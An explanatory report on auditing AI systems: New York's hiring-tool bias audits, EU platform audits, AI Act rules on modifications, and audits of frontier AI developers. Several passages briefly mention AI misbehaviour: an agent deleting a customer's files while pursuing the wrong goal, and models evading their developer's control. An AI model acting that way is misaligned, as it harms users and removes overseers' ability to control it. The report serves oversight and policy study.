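The complete summary would have 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. The combinations matter because the ratio for Black women looks low here, even though the ratio for women overall looks fine. The rule doesn't require any measure of uncertainty, but a reader can calculate one from the group sizes. For Black women, the 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 1.13, so 140 applicants are too few to show whether the tool disadvantages them.

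The employer may use the tool whatever the ratios are, because the city sets no minimum. One of the department's example summaries, for a tool that scores "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, based on 12 applicants.

If the tool only gives scores and the employer sets the cutoff, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a problem at the top of the list. If women made up 480 of the 1,000 applicants above the median, the published ratio would be 0.92, even if women did as badly in the top 100 as in the earlier example, where the ratio was 0.54.

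Readers can catch some errors by adding up the rows. The department's other model summary fails this check. One table lists 408 Hispanic applicants, 204 of them selected by the tool, while the table that divides them by sex lists 395, with 172 selected. The 13 extra applicants in the first table can't account for its 32 extra selections. With the second set of figures, the ratio for Hispanic applicants falls from 0.97 to 0.84.

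### How many New York employers posted an audit

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

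The rest did not necessarily break the law, because an employer needs an audit only if it relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters give a CV tool's ranking and the cover letter equal weight would need no audit, even if another employer using the same tool did. Nobody outside the company can check whether this is true. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where a missing audit may mean a breach, an exempt tool or no tool at all.

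The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. But a longer search also found few audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking and by November 2024 had collected 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

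The two studies' results are closer than they look, because an audit contains many ratios. Wright and colleagues found that 9 of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. If each audit contained 23 independent ratios, each with a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about 40% of audits would include at least one low ratio.

Published audits may also look better than unpublished ones. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it, and some thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the Cornell study began, though it may simply have stopped using the tool. Employers have a reason to hide a bad result, because a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination suit that would cost them far more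 than the city's fines. New York also lets employers decide whether the publication requirement applies to them.

### What the published audits leave out

Applicants often don't state their sex or ethnicity, and 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined left some people out for this reason. Several left out far more people than they included. To see how much this could matter, the researchers assumed that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question and calculated the lowest and highest possible selection rates. With x such people, the lowest rate is:

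selected / (applicants + x)

In the CV tool's summary, 300 applicants have missing data. If all 300 were women and the tool selected none of them, the rate for women would be 132 / 1,300, or 10.2%, and the ratio would fall from 0.89 to 0.69. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. The researchers admit that this assumption is extreme, and the share fell to 28% when they instead assumed that people with missing data resembled the other applicants in sex and ethnicity.

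Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. Under the city's definition, auditors divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio can exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The rule needs to specify such details for even a simple ratio to be repeatable.

The choice of data was a bigger problem. About three quarters of the reports used data from real hiring, but that data was often pooled from several employers, so a reader couldn't tell how the tool had worked at the company that posted the audit. Another 16% used test data. In at least one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit didn't test the tool at all.

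Some companies still described their audits as proof of fairness. One auditor awarded "passes" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it gave a failing result.

### The auditors' own account

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Most approved of the law's aims but thought it worked badly. Auditors had constant difficulty getting data because the vendor often holds it, while the law puts duties on the employer. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial" party and said they had to be aggressive to get the data. Others ran into confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers.

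The rules gave auditors little guidance on sampling. The same auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that would give "stellar results". When data on sex or ethnicity were missing, some auditors inferred them from applicants' names, although the city prohibits this. One client had no data on gender and assumed a 50/50 split because the US population is about evenly divided.

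The interviewees did not agree on what an auditor was. Some prepared clients for an audit, some carried it out, some also advised on repairs, and others certified other people's audits. A few refused the title "auditor" because they gave advice, while others saw no conflict between advising and auditing. Some interviewees said employers had used another department of the same company as the independent auditor. The city's rule excludes anyone employed by the company that uses the tool, so those audits should not have counted.

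These accounts come from 16 people, and auditors have an interest in laws that give them more access and more work. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), which lists data reliability among the law's problems, also comes from inside the industry, from the audit firm Eticas. But the complaints about missing and pooled data match what Gerchick and colleagues found in the published reports, so they probably reflect more than commercial interest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. An audit of the CV tool alone would not show that recruiters reject the bottom of the list unread.

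### How the city enforced its law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waited for complaints, although applicants seldom know whether an employer used a tool the law covers. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective".

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

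Nobody has established that all 17 potential breaches were actual breaches. Even so, finding only one in the same documents suggests that the department either didn't know what to look for or didn't look closely. These were also the easy cases, because the companies had published something. The department agreed to most of the recommendations and promised to route complaints properly and, where appropriate, to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. Interviews and demonstrations might reach employers that have decided the law doesn't cover them, whereas better reviews of published audits won't.

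### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU avoids New York's problem of employers exempting themselves because, under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission designates very large platforms and search engines by name. These are generally the ones that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses each month. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026. Anyone comparing published audits with the Commission's list could see that the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published none by December 2025.

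Each designated service must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check its compliance with the act. It has to give the auditor access to the relevant data and premises, while New York's auditors have no right to such access. For each obligation, the auditor concludes with reasonable assurance that compliance is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A negative conclusion on a single obligation makes the overall opinion negative. A service without a fully positive opinion must explain within a month how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

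The accounting firm KPMG, which carries out some of these audits itself, counted the opinions from the first two rounds in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Platforms published a third round in late 2026.

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 16 | 19 |
| Obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
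| Obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

Nearly every platform appears to have failed if judged by its overall opinion, but to have done well if judged by the conclusions on individual obligations. This happens because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A service with 50 obligations and an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion on each would avoid a negative overall opinion only about 5% of the time. The overall opinion is therefore almost useless for comparing platforms.

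The fall from 11% to 6% is also weaker evidence of progress than it seems. KPMG's percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor could not conclude, so a platform's record improves if its auditor withholds a conclusion that would have been negative. The two years also cover different sets of services, since four were new in 2025. KPMG also had to convert some auditors' opinions. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions in 2024 to the highest share in 2025, but its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the act, and KPMG applied it to every obligation in that article.

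Auditors gave negative verdicts most often where the duty was concrete. Platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. In 2025, 43% of the opinions on this duty were negative, up from 15%. On the much vaguer duty to identify and assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children, only 5% were negative, 45% were positive with comments and 18% reached no conclusion. Platforms may be better at assessing risks than at sending notices, but auditors can also measure whether a notice was late, and they have no comparable measure of whether a risk assessment was shallow.

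### Criticism of the DSA audits, and the auditors' answers

Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, objects that auditors assessing systemic risks mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process. At least three auditors advised a platform to write clearer rules for when a new feature needs an extra risk assessment, without considering whether the platform should have done one for a feature it had already launched. In the CV tool example, this would be like the auditor recommending a policy on retesting without asking whether the seller had skipped a test.

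Reports also gave so little detail about methods and evidence that Albert and other researchers found them hard to judge. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on one narrow duty, letting users label their posts as advertising, and found that the auditors documented compliance in significantly different ways. KPMG concedes that auditors disclosed their testing methods inconsistently. Some auditors tested a platform's internal controls, some tested outcomes directly, and some did both.

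In their defence, auditors say they have no benchmark for systemic risks. KPMG attributes the many comments to the "broad and subjective interpretation" of these duties and wants more guidance. This is a fair point, and the CV tool's auditor would have the same difficulty with the word "acceptable". But an auditor can at least publish the benchmark it used, so that readers can disagree with it.

The sharpest dispute is over withheld opinions. The European Contact Group, an industry group, advises auditors that in many cases they should not reach a conclusion on an obligation the Commission is already investigating. It argues that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on some of the risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and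 TikTok because of Commission investigations, so readers learned least about the platforms that were most suspected of breaking the rules.

The experience of X, formerly Twitter, suggests that auditors could do more. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions despite an open investigation and was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on the risk duties. It found, for instance, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affects those risks. X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but did not produce that assessment. Citing the investigation, X then declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties. It hired another firm, BDO, which followed the industry group's advice and withheld its conclusions where the Commission was investigating.

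The act does not forbid companies from changing auditors, and they may do so for many reasons. AliExpress also changed its auditor. But auditors who saw X replace its strictest critic know that a negative opinion may lose them a client, and their right of access to data does not reduce that risk.

The Commission, unlike New York's department, has used its powers. By January 2026 it had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, according to KPMG. Three had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a €120 million fine on X for breaching transparency duties. The audits' contribution is harder to judge because the Commission makes its own findings. When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may withhold opinions during an investigation. It could require auditors to publish the evidence they gathered even when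 they give no opinion. That would address their worry about contradicting the Commission and still let readers see the evidence.

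## After approval: changes, incidents and repeat assessment

Large platforms must hire an auditor every year, and a New York bias audit is valid for only a year. The EU AI Act sets no such interval for the CV tool. The seller assesses the tool before the first sale and has to repeat the assessment only after a substantial modification.

### Why an assessment goes out of date

A seller that updates its tool every month will soon be selling a version that nobody has assessed. Results can also change without an update, because the pool of applicants changes.

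Suppose version 3.2 shortlists everyone above a fixed score. This lets through 16% of applicants who have mostly worked full-time and 8% of those who have mostly worked part-time, whatever their sex. If 35% of the women and 15% of the men have mostly worked part-time, the selection rates are:

Women: 0.65 × 16% + 0.35 × 8% = 13.2%

Men: 0.85 × 16% + 0.15 × 8% = 14.8%

The impact ratio is 0.89, as in the seller's test. The employer then advertises to parents returning to work, and the share of part-timers among the women rises to 60%. The women's rate falls to 11.2% and the ratio to 0.76, below the seller's limit of 0.8, although the software has not changed.

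Employers also find new uses for a tool. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the tool to assess employees for promotion, feeding it performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never tested it on.

### Four changes to the CV tool

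The amended act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

"Affect" is vague, since a change that raises the impact ratio from 0.89 to 0.95 arguably affects compliance too. CERRE traces the concept to the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding handbook on EU product rules. Under the guide, a change is substantial only if it creates a different kind of hazard or raises the level of risk, so on that reading a change that only improves the system needs no new assessment.

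Retraining on new data of the same kind probably doesn't need a repeat assessment if the seller planned it, set limits for the results and stays within them. If the seller didn't plan it, the need for an assessment depends on whether the results for any group have shifted appreciably. The seller can't know that without repeating its tests, so even a harmless retraining requires testing.

When an employer lowers the shortlisting threshold from 70 points to 60, more applicants get through, recruiters have less time for each, and the ratio for women may rise or fall, even though the code and training data stay the same. A new assessment is probably unnecessary if the seller tested the tool at 60 points and the instructions allow that setting. One is more likely to be needed if the employer lowers the threshold to 40 and the seller tested nothing below 60. The seller can avoid this problem by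 blocking untested settings in the software.

Replacing the underlying language model will usually require a new assessment, because the new model may treat foreign degrees or career breaks differently and the old tests covered only the previous model. CERRE leaves open whether a new assessment is needed, since the provider may have anticipated the replacement. But a line in the technical file that the seller "may upgrade the model" is hardly an assessment of the upgrade. The definition also doesn't depend on who makes the change, so a supplier that replaces the model without notice can leave the seller needing a new assessment.

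Extending the tool to promotion decisions almost certainly requires a new assessment, even if the software stays the same. Annex III lists promotion separately from recruitment, and CERRE assumes that a shift from one listed use to another is substantial. The need for a new assessment is less clear if the tool is extended from office jobs to manual jobs, because both uses are recruitment. But the act's definition of intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, which suggests that a tool assessed only for office jobs needs a new assessment for manual ones.

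The European Commission has promised guidelines on these questions. The *Explanatory Memorandum* to its November 2025 proposal lists them as in preparation, and CERRE still called them forthcoming in June 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published them by early December. CERRE suggests that they include lists of changes that do and don't qualify, as the existing EU guidance on software in medical devices does.

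CERRE also wants the definition to exclude routine updates, so that providers don't delay improvements for fear of a new assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that includes the paper, and large software companies would benefit from a narrow definition. The concern is still reasonable, because a small vendor might put off fixing the software that misreads two-column CVs. But under the Blue Guide, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests or rewrite documents for anything the change leaves unaffected. The seller of the CV tool can do the remaining work itself, while the provider of the stadium's face-recognition system may have to go back to a notified body.

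A seller can't avoid the rule by calling an update a test. The act exempts testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. If the seller ranks half of this month's applicants with a new version, an authority could treat that as deploying a modified system. The act allows real-world tests of high-risk systems under separate rules, which require a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

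### Planning changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, faced this problem earlier. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it significantly changes a device. This requirement suits a hip implant better than software that is retrained on new scans. In December 2022 Congress confirmed that the FDA may approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

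The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends a plan with three parts. For software that marks suspected tumours on chest scans, they might contain the following, with invented figures:

- A description of the changes. The manufacturer will retrain the software on images from two more makes of scanner, but will not extend it to children.
- A protocol for making them. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the release of the update. The new version must find at least 92% of the tumours in a set of scans kept apart from the training data, and do no worse than before on the old scanners.
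- An assessment of their impact. Training on new scanners could make the software less accurate on old ones, for example, which is why the protocol tests both.

If the retrained version finds only 90% of the tumours, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. If it wants to sell the software for use on children, it has to go back to the FDA.

EU law contains the same idea in less detail. A change that the provider planned in the conformity assessment is not a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn after release, the provider must also have determined the change in advance and described it in the technical file.

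The FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer may rely on it, while the seller of the CV tool approves its own. CERRE calls the breadth of the initial assessment a strategic choice. A seller could write a plan that covers retraining, new language models and new types of job, and then never assess the tool again. An authority should therefore treat a change as planned only if the file states which tests the new version had to pass.

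Even a good plan covers only one system. CERRE describes a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. A planned update makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients. The ward program has not changed, but its maker tested it with the old ratings, so it may now raise some alarms too late.

### When the employer becomes the provider

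An employer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. If it extends the purchased CV tool to promotions, it needs a technical file, a risk assessment and a conformity assessment for the tool. The same applies if its HR department retrains the tool enough to modify it substantially. An employer also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the tool, even if it changes nothing else, although a contract can then divide the duties differently.

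The original seller is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must supply documents and technical access and disclose known limitations and failure modes. The exemption for developers that have ruled out conversion into a high-risk system does not seem to help this seller, because its tool is already high-risk.

The seller may not know that it has to help. CERRE notes that the act does not appear to require the employer to tell the original provider about a modification. The seller might first hear about the promotions when an employee sues, so its contract should require the employer to report changes.

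Sometimes a system's use changes without anyone deciding to change it. In another of CERRE's examples, a company gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. HR employees use it to summarise CVs, and some start using it to compare candidates systematically. It is unclear at what point the company becomes the provider of a hiring tool.

### Duties that continue after the sale

The seller must monitor the CV tool for as long as it is in use and check whether it still complies. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start, to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. It had intended to make a template binding but dropped the idea to give providers more flexibility.

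Monitoring depends on data the seller often doesn't have. Employers hold the hiring results, and they may not record applicants' sex or may not want to share it. The act requires employers to monitor the tool according to the instructions and to inform the seller "where relevant", so the instructions should specify which figures to send and how often. The minimum storage period for logs is also too short for a yearly check, because an employer that deletes its logs after six months can't supply twelve months of rankings.

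A seller that has reason to believe the tool no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the employers that use it. An employer that has reason to believe the tool endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must suspend it and inform the seller and the authority.

Providers must also report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. They have to report as soon as they establish that the system caused the incident or probably did, and at the latest by these deadlines:

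| Incident | Days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Widespread infringement, roughly a breach that harms people in several member states | 2 |
| Death | 10 |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 |
| Other breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 |

The provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later. If its investigation would alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause, it must inform the authorities first. Providers supervised by the AI Office report to that office instead. For medical devices, the AI Act requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical-device law has its own reporting rules for injuries.

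These deadlines suit accidents better than discrimination. A hospital knows the day a patient died, but a ratio that slides from 0.89 to 0.76 over six months has no such date and may have a lawful explanation. A seller that waits for a court to find discrimination may report years late, but if every seller reports every low ratio, the authorities will get more reports than they can read. The act required the European Commission to issue guidance on incident reporting by August 2025, but the Commission still listed it as in preparation that November.

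A notified body's certificate lasts four or five years at most, and the body can extend it only after a re-assessment. If a system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't correct it in time, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate. The CV tool has no certificate, so no expiry date triggers a re-assessment. If its seller never substantially modifies it, an assessment from 2028 could still be the only one in 2038.

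For such a tool, a request from an authority may be the only way an outsider discovers that the seller treated a major change as minor. The authority can demand the documents that show compliance and any logs the seller controls, provided it gives reasons. It can also get full access to the training and test data where its task requires this. It can see the source code only if this is necessary to judge compliance and checks based on the documents and data have proved insufficient.

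### Selling before the deadline

A seller can put off all these duties by bringing its tool to market before they start, because the transitional rule exempts older systems until their design changes significantly. That test can have a different result from the test for a substantial modification. If an employer starts using an old CV tool for promotions without altering the software, the purpose is new but the design arguably isn't. A substantial modification is also defined by comparison with the initial conformity assessment, which an old tool may never have had.

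The rule sensibly spares vendors from reconstructing the design history of products built years earlier, which is expensive and often produces a poor file. But it also encourages vendors to hurry to sell a first copy in November 2027 and then leave the design alone. A vendor that discovers in 2029 that its old tool penalises part-time work may hesitate to redesign it, because the change could subject it to the full set of duties. Anti-discrimination law still gives the vendor a reason to act, but only if somebody notices the fault.

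Tools built on another company's language model will probably lose the exemption sooner. Suppliers retire old models, and a vendor that has to switch to a new one will find it hard to argue that the design is unchanged.

Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor that sells the same tool to city councils and private employers may find it simpler to bring every copy into compliance by then. A vendor that sells only to private employers has no final deadline. Setting one for private users, perhaps also in 2030, would have given vendors time to adjust without rewarding them for leaving a design unchanged indefinitely.

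### How often to repeat an assessment

Small updates can add up to a large change. If each of twelve monthly updates lowers the impact ratio by 0.01, no single update looks substantial, but together they lower the ratio from 0.89 to 0.77. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates has become substantial, and weigh it against the extra burden on providers. A less burdensome safeguard is to compare each update with the version the seller originally assessed, rather than with last month's.

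Under continuous assessment, an outside firm would follow the tool's results as they come in and could catch a harmful update within weeks instead of years. But if a full assessment costs €20,000, repeating it for every monthly update would cost €240,000 a year, which might put a small vendor out of business.

More frequent checks don't always give earlier answers. For example, a city council might have 9,000 applicants a year, half of them women, with selection rates of 13.2% for women and 14.8% for men. In an average month, 375 women and 375 men apply, and the 95% interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.63 to 1.27, which is too wide to be useful. A full year of data narrows it to between 0.80 and 0.99. A monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would also raise at least one false alarm in 46% of years, even if the tool treated everyone equally.

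It therefore makes sense to run different checks at different intervals. Resubmitting a set of saved CVs every month can reveal a change in the software almost at once. Measuring each group's selection rate takes about a year of data from a council of this size. The seller could shorten that period by combining several customers' figures, but this could hide a problem at one of them.

An assessor with a permanent connection to the tool may also lose its independence. If the firm has to approve every update, the seller's engineers will start asking it how to get their changes through, and if it approves a harmful update, it will have to investigate its own decision. The AI Act bars notified bodies and their staff from direct involvement in the design, development, marketing or use of high-risk systems, and approving releases every month comes close to such involvement.

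It would be safer for the seller to run the monitoring and decide on releases itself. Once or twice a year, the assessor could arrive unannounced, compare the reported figures with the logs, and put a faulty version into a test copy to see whether the seller's monitoring catches it. If the monitoring misses it, the assessor should report the failure and leave the repair to the seller.

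## Auditing a frontier AI developer

An assessor of the CV tool knows whom the tool affects and what to measure. But the company that trained the language model inside the tool may also sell that model to programmers, hospitals and schools, and nobody can list all its uses in advance. Some of the worst possible harms, such as help with a biological weapon, would come from uses that the company forbids. An auditor of a frontier developer therefore has to examine how the company works as well as the models it sells.

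### From one product to a whole company

Suppose a developer claims that it tests each new model for dangerous abilities, that outsiders can't steal the model's weights and that its own staff use unreleased models safely. An evaluator with access to the released model can check part of the first claim by repeating the tests. The other two claims depend on the company's networks, staff and practices, so an evaluator can't settle them by questioning the model.

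*Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that someone reaches by examining one part and treating it as the whole. For example, an evaluator might find that a chatbot never writes malicious code because a filter blocks the requests, while the company's engineers work every day with a copy that has no filter. The test result would be correct, but it would be a poor guide to what the company's AI could do. The paper wants auditors to look at a developer's software, its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions, and to cover four kinds of risk:

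- People may misuse the model, for instance to carry out a cyberattack.
- The model may behave in ways nobody intended. An agent might delete a customer's files while pursuing the wrong goal.
- Someone may steal the model or its users' data.
- Widespread use may have social effects, such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm.

An auditor may find warning signs in a company's emails that don't appear in its test results. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the 2026 Hugging Face hack, which involved OpenAI's AI. An auditor who interviewed staff and read their messages might have found those concerns before the hack, while one who only tested the models would have had to find the weakness independently.

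### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the first US state to require a yearly outside audit of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Act's terms.

The audit duty applies to a developer that has used more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) to train a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take roughly 29,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the count includes later material modifications as well as the original training. A developer that trains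 a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ in a major revision therefore exceeds the computing threshold.

Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but it is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. If a developer learns to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, the new model may fall below the threshold without being any safer. The revenue test also leaves out a start-up with a powerful model and few customers.

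The act concerns catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The auditor would therefore have no reason to check whether the language model inside the CV tool ranks women lower, even if it did so for every employer in Illinois.

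Developers must begin identifying themselves to the state in January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duties to write a safety framework and be audited start a year later. A company that first qualifies after that has 90 days to hire an auditor.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and assesses the internal controls meant to keep it compliant. Under the act, the auditor must be an independent third party with demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier model safety, so an accountancy licence alone shouldn't be enough. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied. If it hasn't, the auditor must explain each deviation and recommend improvements.

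Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must keep the report for as long as the model exists and five years after that. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the act also sets rules on the auditor's access.

Auditors must work consistently with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accountancy, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to an established body of rules for auditing a company's accounts. Some of those rules suit AI well, such as the requirements that auditors be independent, plan their work and collect enough evidence. But the rules were written for financial audits, and they don't specify how many attempts to extract weapon-making advice from a model would be enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes standards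 for cooperation between AI companies and outside assessors as "nascent". Two competent firms could therefore do very different amounts of testing, and each could argue that it had followed best practice.

Accountants and AI specialists have started to combine their methods. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, mentions a joint service from the accountants' institute AICPA and AIUC, an AI assurance company. The service pairs a conventional examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Desai's firm sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in this market.

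Under the Illinois act, the developer hires its own auditor. The state can charge developers for the cost of administering the act, but unlike Gujarat, it does not pay auditors from a common fund. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. This would help them find gaps in their records and see how strict a firm is before choosing it for the required audit.

### When the company writes its own framework

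Much of what the Illinois auditor checks will come from the developer's own frontier AI framework, a public document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The developer chooses the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, but the law requires the framework to describe them, along with the safeguards the developer then applies and how it protects unreleased weights.

Critics can object that a developer will pass easily if it promises little. Suppose one company commits to having 40 people without training in biology plan laboratory tasks before each release, 20 with the model and 20 with only a search engine. If the group with the model does at least 10% better, the company will hold back the model until it has blocked that kind of help. Another company promises to "consider appropriate safeguards where risks are significant". An auditor can easily show that the first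 company skipped a test, but would struggle to show that the second failed to consider something. The first company might get a report that lists a deviation and the second a clean report, even if the first company's model is safer.

But without an audit, nobody outside the companies could tell whether either had done what it promised. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents independent verification as Illinois's main addition to earlier laws, which rely on developers' own accounts. A company also can't quietly drop a promise it has broken, because it must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. Lawmakers would have struggled to set the thresholds themselves, since experts disagree on them and a figure chosen in 2026 might no longer make sense by the first audit in 2028.

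Fines are not a reliable way to make frameworks stricter, because a vague promise is hard to violate and the fines are small relative to revenue. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, which is 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the act covers.

The reply therefore addresses the risk that a developer breaks its promises, but not the risk that it promises too little. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let auditors define their own metrics and criteria instead of only confirming the company's. A smaller step would be for the Illinois auditor to add a page on whether the framework's thresholds are precise enough to test. Customers could then see why one developer's clean report means less than another's.

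### Outside evaluation in the EU

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, emphasises testing the model more than auditing the company. The AI Act gives extra duties to developers whose models pose "systemic risk", and the code is a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

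Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. They can do without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process. They can also do without them if they searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

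The first exception avoids repeating the same tests for a slightly smaller version of a known model. The second is riskier, because good evaluators are scarce and the developer has some control over how attractive the work is. A call that offers ten days of access and forbids publication may well attract no applicants. The AI Office could ask to see the terms of the call before accepting that no evaluator was available.

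Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. A developer that does not sign is still bound by the AI Act's duties, but has to show in some other way that it meets them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

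1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company corrects the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
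4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Desai objects that the accord doesn't specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could meet its commitment by hiring either a firm that helped design its controls or one with no other ties to it.

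*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to dates. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have the board committee meet. There is no date for the auditors' findings.

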